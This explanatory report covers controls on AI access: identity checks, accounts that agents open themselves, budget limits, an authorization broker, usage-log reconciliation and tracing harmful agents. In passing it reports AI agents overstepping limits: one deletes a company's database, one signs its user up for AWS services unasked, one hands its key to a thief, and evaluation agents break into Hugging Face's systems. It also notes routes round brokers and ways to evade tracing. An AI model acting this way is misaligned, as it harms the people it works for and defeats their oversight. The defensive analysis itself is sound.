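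In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require such checks from companies that rent out computers for advanced AI development. As Ansari summarises the reasoning, a government can intervene through access to cloud computing, much as anti-money-laundering law uses banks. Heim and colleagues later suggested that these companies could also keep records, verify claims and enforce rules.

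In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity requirement was based on an executive order of January 2021, and the reporting requirement was based on President Biden's AI order of October 2023.

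The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. That order required the department to propose regulations but did not itself require cloud companies to check their customers. Ansari's September 2026 review still describes customer checks as a recommendation from researchers and cites no law requiring them for model access.

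A duty on companies that rent out computers would cover different people from a duty on model providers. The proposed rule concerned infrastructure on which customers run software they choose, so it probably would not have covered someone who only sent requests to Claude or GPT. A duty on model providers would miss someone who rents a machine and runs an open-weight model on it.

Ansari points out that training usually involves a few large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs, while model use involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. A cloud company could investigate a customer who wants thousands of processors for three months, but a model provider could not investigate everyone who spends $5. A sensible duty would therefore apply above some level of use or only to dangerous capabilities. The companies' cyber programmes already take the second approach.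 A threshold based on use would have to count related accounts together, because otherwise a network could stay below it by splitting its requests among them.

Ansari also compares three regimes based on the amount of computing used in training: the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order, and an emerging, non-binding British code. Only the EU's is in force, and its computing threshold creates no duty to identify a model's users. The identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore seem to be largely company policy. Other laws, such as US sanctions, still limit whom the companies may serve, and Anthropic cites legal obligations as one reason for its checks.

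### Privacy, exclusion and mistakes

Identity checks create a record that links a person's face and passport to an AI account. TechRadar reported worries that Anthropic might use this data for other purposes. Anthropic denies this, saying that it doesn't train models on the data and shares it only with its verification partners, except where the law requires disclosure. Customers can't verify these claims themselves.

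A larger concern is that a provider can combine a verified name with the content of requests. Anthropic generally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt. Ansari argues that a law requiring providers to monitor individual requests would resemble communications surveillance more than financial reporting. The intrusion seems justified in the cyber programmes, because the work is dangerous and members choose to apply, but it would be much harder to justify for somebody who wants help with a letter.

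Verification also excludes people. OpenAI accepts only physical documents from the countries it supports, and rejects expired passports. In the forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a customer's verification had failed because of a language mismatch in the document scan, and the customer learned that they could not retry and that support staff could not reset the process. Anthropic allows several attempts and provides a help form.

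Independent researchers can't apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher levels, however good their record. Organisations outside the United States may also hesitate to describe their critical systems in an application that the US government helps to review. Ordinary models remain available to all of them but are less useful for security work. Many defenders were getting frequent refusals from leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Attackers can avoid the application process by using stolen accounts or open-weight models.

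When fraud is rare, even a good detector flags many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 22,800 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so if the provider suspends them all, about three in ten suspensions are mistakes. Additional evidence, such as shared payment cards or simultaneous activity, helps but can also mislead. An agency may pay for several clients' accounts with one card, and a company's agents may all start work at nine o'clock.

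Providers have good reasons to suspend an account before hearing the customer's side. A warning gives a fraudster time to move to other accounts, and a detailed explanation helps the fraudster avoid detection next time. Neither reason justifies a slow appeal. An honest company whose agents have all stopped needs an answer within hours or days, preferably from someone who did not make the original decision. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, but its verification page gives no deadline for appeals against a ban. When the evidence is uncertain, throttling does less harm than suspension and gives the provider time to check.

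### Commercial power and the Cursor decision

A provider can use the same controls for business reasons. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models after SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, about eleven weeks later. The announcement does not show whether access ended that day.

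OpenAI has a reasonable case for choosing its customers. Few companies would want to supply a competitor's subsidiary, especially if the competitor might learn from the models' answers. Cursor can also run other companies' models, such as the Claude model that deleted PocketOS's database, so its users would keep the tool. But they would lose OpenAI's models because of a change of ownership they had no part in. Eleven weeks is enough time to switch a simple agent to another model, but perhaps not to retest an agent that a business depends on.

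The possibility of losing access can also influence companies that never lose it. A start-up that builds its product on one provider's models may hesitate to compete with that provider or to accept investment from one of the provider's rivals. Few companies offer models of the highest quality, so the start-up may not find an equivalent replacement.

Mandatory identity checks could increase this power by giving providers more information about their customers and a respectable reason to turn some away. They would also favour large providers that can afford the checks. Governments that require the checks should also require providers to state whether a refusal is for safety or commercial reasons, and to give notice of commercial refusals. When the stated reason is safety, customers should be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

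## Accounts and keys that agents obtain themselves

Most controls on keys and accounts assume that a person opened the account and gave the agent its key. In 2026 several companies began to let agents do both. An account that an agent obtains this way can be "unregistered" in three different senses, and each one defeats different controls:

| Sense of "unregistered" | What it defeats |
|---|---|
| No person completed the sign-up | Checks that need a person, such as a code sent by phone or a manager's approval |
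| The provider does not know the customer | Identity checks, bans on returning customers, collection of unpaid bills |
| The employer's inventory does not list the credential | The employer's budgets, logs, key rotation and revocation |

An inventory is the employer's list of the accounts and credentials that its staff and agents use. An account can be missing from it even if the provider knows who the customer is, for example when an employee signs up with a passport and a personal card. But an agent might open an account through its employer's purchasing system without human help, and both the provider and the employer would know whose it was.

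### An account through Stripe

In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026) announced a protocol that it had designed with Stripe, a payment company. It lets a coding agent get an account, a way to pay and an API token, which until then the user had to arrange. The process runs as follows:

1. The user signs in to Stripe and starts a project.
2. The agent requests a catalogue of available services and picks one, such as registering a web domain.
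3. Stripe vouches for the user's identity to Cloudflare. For a paid service it also sends a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the customer without showing the agent a card number.
4. Cloudflare opens an account if the user's email address does not have one yet, and returns an API token.
5. The agent uses the token to publish its program.

A person still has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service and, if the Stripe account has no payment method, provide one when the agent asks. No other step needs a human. By default, Stripe lets the agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Cloudflare suggests budget alerts for customers who raise this limit, but the alerts do not stop an agent from spending.

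Cloudflare knows such a customer only as well as Stripe does. Any platform with signed-in users can take Stripe's place in the protocol, so Cloudflare would have little evidence of a customer's identity if the platform asked its users only for an email address.

If the user's email address is already linked to a Cloudflare account, the user can grant the agent access to that account instead. A new account is safer in one respect, because it starts empty and an agent that repeats the PocketOS agent's mistake can delete only what it has built itself. An existing account may contain the company's live websites. Cloudflare's announcement describes a spending limit but no limit on what the agent can do with the token.

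### Accounts that expire after an hour

In June 2026 Cloudflare also stopped requiring a sign-in for short experiments. Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* that an agent working in the background gets stuck at a login page and may choose another company's service. Now, when an agent without a login tries to publish a program through Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool, Wrangler shows it a message about a temporary option.

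If the agent chooses this option, Cloudflare opens an account, gives Wrangler an API token and supplies a link for a person to claim the account. The agent can keep revising and republishing its program for 60 minutes, after which Cloudflare deletes the account if nobody has claimed it. In Cloudflare's demonstration, the user told an agent to publish a simple program and ask no questions. The agent discovered the temporary option, published the program and checked that it worked. A user could therefore have a Cloudflare account for an hour without knowing it.

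Until someone claims the account, it is unregistered in all three senses, and its expiry is the main protection. An hour is long enough to test a program, but also to run a fraudulent website. Each account expires separately, so Cloudflare also needs to limit how many an agent can open in a row. Chatterjee and colleagues say the accounts have limitations but do not list them.

Claiming the account makes both it and any databases the agent created in it permanent. If an employee claims it with a personal login, the company's program and data end up in an account the company does not control. An employer that allows temporary accounts should therefore require staff to claim them with a company login and add them to the inventory at that point.

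### AWS's new sign-up

Opening an AWS account used to require a person to do more. The older procedure, which AWS still documents, includes a phone call or text message with a verification code. It also creates a root user, which has access to everything in the account.

In September 2026 AWS began offering some new customers a simpler sign-up procedure. They sign in with a Google, GitHub or Apple login, and most do not need a credit card, according to Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions*. The account comes as a "project" with $100 in credits. Micah Walter, an architect at AWS, pasted text from the first screen into his coding agent, which installed AWS's tools and logged him in. He then asked the agent for a service that gives out sequential numbers. A few minutes later the service was running at a public address, and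 Walter had not written any permission rules.

On a paid plan, each project has a monthly spending limit of $20 or more, and AWS pauses the project when its spending reaches that limit. The limit doesn't restrict what the project's components can access, and the agent may have set those permissions. Help Net Security advises anyone reviewing such an account to check the permissions rather than assume that a person chose them. The permissions seem to remain even if the customer later moves the account into an AWS Organization, which manages many accounts under central rules.

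By November an agent could start the sign-up itself. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) summarises a 24 November post describing this by Rohini Gaonkar, a developer advocate at AWS. AWS does not seem to have published a separate announcement. The user asks Claude Code to set up AWS, and the agent calls a sign-up tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use external tools. AWS creates the account and gives the agent temporary credentials, so it can start work at once.

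The new procedure creates no root user and no long-lived access key, which removes two common causes of serious theft. Ganglani is more worried about who approved the spending. The account starts outside the employer's AWS Organization, so the employer's central rules do not apply to it. It needs no payment card until the credits run out or six months have passed, so the finance department may not notice it. The customer then has to upgrade to a paid plan, which is irreversible and covers every project in the account. Ganglani calls the spending limit optional, while Help Net Security describes it as part of the upgrade, so customers should check that they have one.

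AWS offers tools for supervising agents. AWS (2026) announced in May that its MCP server was generally available, with permission rules and logs for the calls agents make through it. According to Ganglani, customers have to turn on most of these protections themselves, and the quick sign-up skips them. AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* says the company is releasing the new procedure to a limited number of customers.

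Agents may also sign up for services without being asked. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services, and Posta was not sure what else it had changed. One anecdote does not show how often this happens, but an agent that can open accounts may treat signing up for a service as part of a repair.

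### Paying without an account

An agent can also buy a service without an account. HTTP, the protocol for web requests, reserves error code 402 for "payment required", and a newer protocol called x402 uses it to charge for individual requests. The server answers an unpaid request with the code, a price and a reference number. The agent pays, then repeats the request with proof of payment, and the server returns the data.

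The proof of payment replaces the API key, but it normally covers one purchase, so a stolen copy is much less useful to a thief. The seller loses the controls that come with accounts, such as asking for a passport at sign-up or suspending an account after misuse. It can refuse payments from a particular source, but the buyer may have others. Control over spending moves to whoever runs the agent's wallet or payment service.

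| Route | What a person does | What the seller knows about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare through Stripe | Signs in to Stripe and accepts the terms | What Stripe vouches for |
| Temporary Cloudflare account | Nothing, unless someone claims it | No identity until someone claims it |
| AWS's September sign-up | Signs in with an existing login | The login, and often no card |
| Payment per request | Nothing at the time of purchase | That somebody has paid |

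None of these routes seems to add the new credential to an employer's inventory automatically.

Most x402 systems use cryptocurrency. Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, built a research prototype that applies the same exchange to ordinary money and adds a spending policy. It imitates UPI, India's system for instant bank payments, but does not move real money. The payment service accepts a payment of amount a only if

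a ≤ M and S + a ≤ B

where M is the most that one request may cost, S is the amount already spent that day and B is the daily budget. In the prototype, M is 10 and B is 100. An agent that has spent $95 can therefore pay $5 for another request but not $8.

After a payment, the service issues a signed, single-use token that expires soon. The server marks the token as used when it returns the data, and refuses the token if the agent or a thief presents it again. If the agent repeats a payment request because the connection failed, the service returns the token it has already issued instead of charging again.

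Uddin and colleagues compared free access, payment without a policy, and payment with the policy, in situations that included overspending, reused tokens and forged tokens. The system blocked all 20 reused tokens and all 20 invalid ones. The policy blocked 30 more requests and reduced total spending from $550 to $400, a saving of $5 for each additional blocked request. The share of successful requests fell from 67 to 53 per cent. Any rule that refuses purchases saves money, and the experiment does not show whether the agent needed the purchases that were blocked.

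The delay is also unclear. The paper's summary gives an average of 87 milliseconds for payment, but its results list averages of 442 and 477 milliseconds for the two versions with payment. Each payment request to the prototype specifies whether the policy applies, which is convenient for an experiment but would let an agent in a live system turn off its own budget.

### Limits that add up

Stripe's limits add up across providers, as separate caps at several model providers do. A limit of $100 a month at each of 12 providers permits $1,200 a month unless something totals the spending. If ten employees each run one such agent through their own Stripe accounts, the company could owe $12,000 a month even though no agent has exceeded a limit.

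The total is easy to underestimate when the limits cover different periods. Suppose an agent can buy services in three ways:

| Where the agent spends | Limit | Most it can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 providers through Stripe | $100 a month each | $1,200 |
| 5 AWS projects | $20 a month each | $100 |
| One seller paid per request | $100 a day | $3,000 |
| Total | | $4,300 |

No provider's limit is above $100. A model gateway would not cap the total across providers, because it counts only the model calls that pass through it. Stripe is better placed to apply one budget to all 12 providers, since it handles their payments, but Cloudflare's announcement mentions only the limit for each provider.

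An employer could instead give the agent a prepaid balance of $300 and no other means of payment, which would limit its total spending across all services. This limit works well for services that charge before they deliver, but late charges and automatic top-ups weaken it, as they do with prepaid credit for model calls.

A dollar total also leaves out anything free. A temporary Cloudflare account costs nothing, and a new AWS account comes with credits, so an agent could collect several of each without reducing any balance.

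### Why approving a purchase is not enough

An agent can obtain something too powerful without exceeding its budget. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that approving a purchase and approving the use of what was bought are separate decisions. Some cloud platforms already make a similar distinction. AWS requires one permission to start a rented computer and another to attach a role to it, which is a set of permissions that programs on the computer can use. Zhu and Wang want a common rule that applies to all providers and also covers free services, credentials and new agents.

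They argue for inspecting what arrives because two purchases with identical records can deliver different things. The record covers who asked, which service received the request, the price, the approval, the item ordered and the receipt. These can all match even though one purchase delivers a read-only machine and the other a machine with administrator rights. If the task permits only the read-only machine, a rule based only on the record has to give the same answer in both cases. Approving both admits the administrator rights, and refusing both rejects the machine that the task needs.

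Improving the payment check cannot solve this, because the record doesn't contain the necessary information. The only alternative to inspection is a reliable guarantee from the provider about the most a product can do.

### A $20 machine with administrator rights

Zhu and Wang put a broker between the agent and every provider. Before the agent starts, the person or system that issues its authority signs an "envelope", which sets out what the agent may acquire for a task and in what combinations. In their example, the agent may spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The purchase then has six stages:

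1. Propose. The agent requests the machine. The broker checks the request against the envelope and issues a permit to order it, which does not include permission to use whatever arrives.
2. Reserve. The broker obtains proof that the $20 is available and set aside.
3. Dispatch. The broker saves the order and sends it to the provider with a unique key. If the connection fails, the broker repeats the same key, so the provider can recognise a retry.
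4. Quarantine. The provider delivers the machine and its credential, and the broker stores them where the agent cannot reach them.
5. Resolve. The broker asks the provider what the credential permits. The answer is administrator rights, with effects on outside networks.
6. Activate. The broker compares this answer with the envelope and refuses to activate the machine.

The agent paid the right price for the right product and has a valid receipt, but it cannot use the machine. Someone still has to delete the machine or arrange a narrower credential, and the $20 may be lost.

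If the credential had been read-only, the broker would have given the agent a "handle", a reference that works only through the broker, instead of the credential itself. The agent would also have needed a new permit for each later action that the envelope protects. The broker checks the current rules before it issues each permit and again at the moment of the action. If the provider had widened the machine's permissions after the purchase, the broker would have refused the next action.

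The credential brokers described earlier hide a key from the agent but forward requests under whatever permissions the key has. Zhu and Wang's broker also checks whether those permissions are acceptable.

### Free workers, refunds and forbidden pairs

In a second example, the envelope allows an agent one active worker, meaning another agent or program that acts for it. The agent signs up four times under different names and gets a free worker each time. A budget can't stop this because the agent spends nothing. Zhu and Wang's broker traces the four names to the same controller and counts the workers together, so it activates one and leaves the other three in quarantine. A second envelope from the same issuer for the same controller does not restart the count.

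The broker therefore has to consider everything the agent already has, not just the new item. Zhu and Wang express the envelope's safety rule as a test Φ on H, the complete collection of active resources and the links between them. They require that

if Φ(H) is true and H′ is a reduced version of H, then Φ(H′) is also true

A reduced version has fewer resources, narrower permissions or shorter validity. Under this requirement, removing or restricting a resource cannot make an acceptable collection unacceptable.

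Such a rule can also forbid combinations of abilities. An employer might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both, because an agent with both abilities could leak the data. If the agent tried to buy both, the broker would approve the first purchase and refuse the second, whereas a system that checks each purchase alone would approve both.

In the refund example, an agent may hold only one credential. It buys one, requests a refund and buys another. The refund restores its budget, but if the provider never disabled the first credential, the agent now has two working credentials. To prevent this, the broker records payment, delivery and authority separately, so it can list a resource as refunded but still active. It allows another credential only after it has reliable evidence that the first no longer works. The agent's own report or the deletion of a local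 copy is not sufficient evidence.

### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove eight properties of the design:

| Subject | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Quarantine | Payment or delivery alone never makes a resource usable |
| Origin | Every usable resource traces back to one current envelope |
| Total authority | Acquisitions never take the agent beyond its envelope |
| Splitting | Dividing an order among names or envelopes does not get round a limit |
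| Crashes and retries | One delivered item never becomes two active ones |
| Refunds | A refund does not make room for another resource |
| Changed rules | Old permits stop working when a relevant policy, identity or resource changes |
| Later actions | Every action the broker accepted was within the rules at that moment |

The proofs depend on eleven assumptions. Some are common in security research, for example that nobody can forge a signature and that the broker's database never saves only part of a change. Others would be hard to meet with current services.

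The eight guarantees depend above all on every acquisition and every protected use passing through the broker. Zhu and Wang do not claim this for general shell commands, direct network access or unregistered MCP servers. But coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, and both Wrangler and Stripe's project tool run as commands. An agent with ordinary network access could open a temporary Cloudflare account without going through the broker, and none of the guarantees would apply to that account. An operator would have to block connections that bypass the broker, as with a model gateway.

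The broker also needs a quarantine, where it can hold a new credential before the agent can use it. In the Cloudflare protocol, Stripe's tool stores the token securely but makes it available to the agent immediately. To add a quarantine, the employer would have to run that tool inside the broker and give the agent only a handle. Zhu and Wang treat a service that doesn't allow this as unsuitable for activation.

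Another assumption is that the broker can find out everything about a resource that matters to the envelope. If it cannot observe a permission exactly, it has to assume the broadest permission that the evidence allows, or refuse the resource. This is safe, but it could make the broker reject useful services whose providers describe permissions poorly. Somebody also has to write and maintain a profile for each provider.

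Finally, the broker must identify who controls each account. It can track accounts it opened itself, but it may not detect one that the agent opened elsewhere under another name. An unclaimed temporary account is an extreme case, because even Cloudflare does not know who the customer is. The design does not allow a resource to be activated when the identity is ambiguous.

### Staged tests

Zhu and Wang tested the design with simulated purchases and local programs. They made no payments, opened no online accounts and rented no cloud computers. The main set had 60 cases, divided equally among paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The reference program accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The unsafe cases included stronger permissions than ordered, split orders, reused credit, duplicate deliveries and rules that changed just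 before an action.

A separately written checker gave the same results on these 60 cases and on 40 more detailed ones. It also rejected all 89 records that Zhu and Wang deliberately falsified. This makes a simple programming error less likely, although the same researchers designed both programs and the cases.

Two further tests used components from real agent programs, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In the first, the components completed all 54 calls to local test servers. In the second, Zhu and Wang passed 18 of these calls through the broker to Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. The two harmless cases finished normally. In the 16 unsafe cases, the broker sent Docker no unauthorised command to start a container. No language model took part, so nothing was actively looking for a way round the broker.

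These results show that the prototype follows its rules in cases its designers had thought of, but not how often it would fail in use. The 40 unsafe cases are not a random sample of real ones, and even if they were, a system that failed 7 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. Zhu and Wang base their broader claims on the proofs rather than the test counts, and the proofs hold only under the assumptions.

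They also examined 32 parts of five outside sources to see whether existing systems supply the information a broker needs, and no single part was enough. Receipts and similar records cover the transaction, but the permissions of the delivered resource usually have to come from the provider. A broker that worked with many providers would therefore need their cooperation, or at least reliable ways to query them.

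### Adopting part of the design

An employer can benefit from adopting only part of the architecture. It can give its agents one approved route for opening accounts and block the others on the network. A program on that route can record each new token's owner, purpose, permissions and expiry date in the inventory before releasing it. The program should track the number of accounts as well as spending, since free accounts don't appear in a spending total.

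The disadvantage is delay, because an agent working overnight would have to stop until a person approved each token, and staff might then look for ways round the rule. The employer could release read-only credentials and test accounts without company data automatically, and send requests for administrator rights to a person. In Zhu and Wang's example, the agent would get its $20 machine within seconds if it arrived as ordered. Otherwise, somebody would look at the machine in the morning.

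## What usage logs and billing records can show

An agent that opens its own accounts may be missing from its company's inventory, but the model provider still records its calls. The provider also records calls that a thief makes with a stolen key. These records can reveal problems that limits did not stop, although some records are far more detailed than others.

### What each record contains

A provider's usage log has an entry for each request, but the usage reports that customers download usually contain only totals. OpenAI's *Usage* lists the number of requests, input tokens and output tokens in a given period, but not the text of any request. Customers can break down these totals by API key, project, user or model. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes similar totals by the minute, hour or day. These usually appear within five minutes of a request.

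OpenAI and Anthropic both report costs separately from usage. OpenAI can break costs down by key, while Anthropic reports them only by the day and breaks them down by workspace or by description, such as input tokens for a particular model. An invoice may contain even less detail. According to OpenAI's *Exporting monthly usage details from the API Usage Dashboard*, its invoices to enterprise customers have omitted detailed API costs since 1 April 2026, so these customers now have to export them.

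Customers may have to turn on logging to keep the content of requests. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that Bedrock can save full requests and responses to the customer's own storage, but this is off by default. Permiso had to enable it before its decoy account could record what the thieves asked. A sample log entry from Sumo Logic, which sells log-analysis software, includes the time, account, caller, model and request text.

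| Question | Usage report | Cost data or invoice | Log with content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which key? | Yes, if the call used one | At OpenAI, in the cost data; at Anthropic, only the workspace | The caller's identity |
| Which model? | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| How much? | Requests and tokens | Money | Tokens for each request |
| When? | To the minute at best | The day or the billing period | The exact time |
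| What did the agent ask? | No | No | Yes |

These records identify individual agents only if the customer arranges it, for example by giving each agent its own key. Bedrock customers can also tag requests with details such as a user's name, then estimate each user's cost by multiplying tokens by list prices. AWS's *Per-request metadata tagging* warns that this estimate leaves out discounts, spending commitments and free allowances unless the customer adds them.

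### Comparing the provider's totals with the company's own

A company can check the provider's totals against its own records of what its agents did. For this it needs a record of each call, with the time, agent, task, key, model and token counts. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for the agent and the conversation. The company then calculates, for each key and period,

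remainder = P − (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

where P is the provider's total and t₁ to tₙ are the amounts that the company recorded for each task.

Suppose the coding agent in the earlier example, which has its own key with a $150 cap, records 500 calls in a month, but the provider reports 620. The 120 extra calls cost $28.80 at the same size and price. They bring the total charge to $148.80, so the cap would not have stopped them.

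A remainder often has an innocent cause. OpenAI's reports use UTC, so a company that works in local time may be comparing different days. OpenAI also records usage and spending slightly differently, so its usage and cost figures may not match exactly, according to *Usage*, a mirrored copy of its API reference. Anthropic's cost report includes code execution, which its usage report omits, but leaves out the cost of Priority Tier, its reserved-capacity option. Calls from the Workbench, Anthropic's web page for trying out prompts, have no key attached.

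The pattern of the remainder can help to narrow down the cause:

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Extra calls while a task is running | Retries after a lost connection | A loop, or subagents that nobody recorded |
| Extra calls while no task is running | A developer's test | A stolen key |
| Calls to a model that the agent never uses | A change of settings | A stolen key or a misled agent |
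| Recorded calls that the provider doesn't report | A delay in the provider's data | An agent that used another account's key |

If an agent finds and uses another company's key, this is easy to overlook because its own employer's bill falls. Only the employer's task records show that the work took place, and these records have to come from a program the agent can't alter. Otherwise, the agent could also leave out calls it made on its own key.

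### Three weeks of theft at METR

In March 2026 someone stole an API key from METR, the evaluation organisation, and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, or roughly $1,200 an hour, but METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it free credits.

METR (2026) describes how the key was stolen. A researcher was running agents on a personal computer rented from Amazon, which held a key for METR's account for public models. The researcher had deliberately put the machine on the internet behind a Google login, but the app running on it was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI model). A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check, so anyone could reach the machine for several days. The thief asked one of the agents for its key, which the agent revealed, and also set up lasting access to the machine.

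METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner. Staff were used to heavy token use and strange errors, because its evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce such errors, including rate limit errors that don't reflect heavy use. Its internal dashboard did not show all users when the provider was refusing requests because of rate limits. And because the credits were free, there was no bill to attract attention and no natural limit on spending. METR could not set a spending limit on this kind of key at the time.

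The same theft would have been obvious in a small account. At $1,200 an hour, a thief would have exceeded the usual monthly spending of the Mexican company in the Gemini case within nine minutes. METR's normal use was so heavy that the total alone didn't look wrong. Staff discovered the theft when they realised that a large increase in usage did not belong to any evaluation. METR could probably have found it much sooner by regularly reconciling the provider's totals with its list of evaluations.

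METR then revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the rented machine, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also informed the AI company. METR's own investigation and a separate one by Calif, a security consultancy, found no compromise beyond the one key. The researcher had no access to the credentials for unreleased models, which METR keeps behind separate barriers.

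Since the theft, METR has tightened its rules for putting credentials on outside machines, and it formally reviews apps before researchers publish them. It monitors keys for unusual use, makes credentials expire sooner, and has added spending alerts "where possible", so some keys may still lack them. It has also tried to remove meaningless alerts, because staff had learned to ignore errors.

### Why most alarms are false

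A provider can search its records for stolen keys automatically. False alarms are a problem here, as they are in the search for false accounts, and a worse one if stolen keys are rarer. The share of alarms that are correct is

d × s / (d × s + f × (N − s))

where N is the number of keys, s is the number of stolen ones, d is the share of stolen keys that the detector catches, and f is the share of other keys that it wrongly flags.

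Suppose a provider has 10,000 keys, of which five are stolen. A detector catches all five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,995. It raises about 105 alarms, and under 5 per cent of them are correct. If each alarm takes staff 20 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 35 hours.

The detector already catches every theft, so the way to improve this result is to reduce false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent keys, it would raise about 15 alarms, and a third would be correct. Alternatively, the provider could require a second sign of theft, such as use from an unfamiliar network. If 1 per cent of innocent keys showed this sign, and the two signs were unrelated, only about one false alarm would remain. In practice the signs are often related. For example, a company that moves its agents to a new cloud platform might change its network and usage pattern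 on the same day.

The customer knows whether it has launched a new agent, so it can often tell faster than the provider whether a suspicious total is legitimate. If the total is the provider's only evidence, the provider should usually ask the customer before revoking the key, unless the losses are growing quickly.

### Half the evidence each at Hugging Face and OpenAI

When an agent harms an outsider, the victim may not know which provider to ask. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of finding the responsible account "agent attribution". Its main example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation.

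Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own systems and began to reconstruct what the agents had done, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. OpenAI had the evaluation records and separately noticed unusual activity there. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

Each company still needed the other's evidence. In an update to its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks. OpenAI was both the provider and the operator in this case, but the operator is usually the provider's customer, so a third party has the records of the agent's tools and instructions.

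Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining records from several companies, but argue that this method is too slow for the number of incidents agents will cause. Their evidence is indirect, mainly growth in reported software flaws and a forecast of how many business applications will include agents.

### A signal that the provider can search for

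Their proposal works by putting something distinctive into the material that the agent reads. An agent sends what it has read to the model, so the signal should also appear in the provider's log. The procedure has four steps:

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a signal where it expects the agent to read it, and notes when the agent does so.
2. It sends the signal and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
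3. The provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The provider identifies the matching accounts. It can act on them itself or return them to the authorised party for investigation or legal proceedings.

If the agent answers messages, the authorised party can simply send it the signal. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authorised party has to guess where it will go next and place the signal there. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone else.

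The simplest signal is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference number in a customer's message, for which the provider looks for an exact match. This works well unless ordinary processing alters the text before it reaches the model. A voice agent may transcribe the number incorrectly, or a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising a page.

A signal can also be a feature of meaning or style, such as an angry caller, a particular topic or a web page laid out like a shop's catalogue. These features survive rewording, but each is common, so the authorised party uses several together. In the experiments with conversations, it had a list of 30 features, from which it could secretly draw five in 142,506 ways. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise the features, estimates how many of the five appear in each session. The provider reports any session with at least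 a chosen number of them, such as three.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested both kinds of signal on artificial conversations, web pages from a public archive, and security exercises in which an agent attacked practice websites to find a hidden piece of text. The tests involved no real customers or provider logs.

The search recovered every distinctive string that reached the model in the conversations and exercises. The main difficulty was getting the strings to the model. On web pages, the visible strings that the paper reports in detail reached the model more than 60 per cent of the time, even after another language model had extracted the page's text. Filenames and visible text worked better than hidden labels.

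The results for meaning-based signals, with five features planted each time, were less precise:

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked items found | Unmarked items wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Security exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The first two error rates come from about 180,000 unmarked conversations and 200,000 unmarked pages. The rate for security exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, and the detection rate for those exercises seems to come from 28 marked ones. The marked web pages and exercises were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text and may have improved the results.

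If 10,000 sessions are active in the window and one belongs to the harmful agent, the provider would wrongly match about 150 sessions if they are conversations, or 1,060 if they are web sessions. A stricter test wrongly matches fewer sessions but misses more agents. When the researchers planted nine features in a conversation and required six for a match, they found 79 per cent of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2 per cent of the others, or about 20 in 10,000.

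Repeating the test could help rule out innocent accounts. If the authorised party plants a new combination an hour later, and the same 10,000 accounts are active, only about two innocent accounts would match both times by chance. The harmful agent's account would match both times about 93 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but a company whose agents handle complaints all day might match every combination that includes an angry caller.

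Some operators will try to avoid tracing by altering the content their agent reads before it reaches the provider. Distinctive strings offer little protection against this. Signals based on meaning hold up better because the agent often needs the information that carries them. In the experiments, these signals remained easy to detect on web pages but not in conversations. In the least favourable test with five features, the provider found only 19 per cent of marked conversations. Altering the content also made agents worse at their tasks or removed useful information, although the researchers mostly measured these effects under different settings. The protocol therefore looks less reliable for scams by chat or phone than for agents that read websites.

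### The cost of a search and what it assumes

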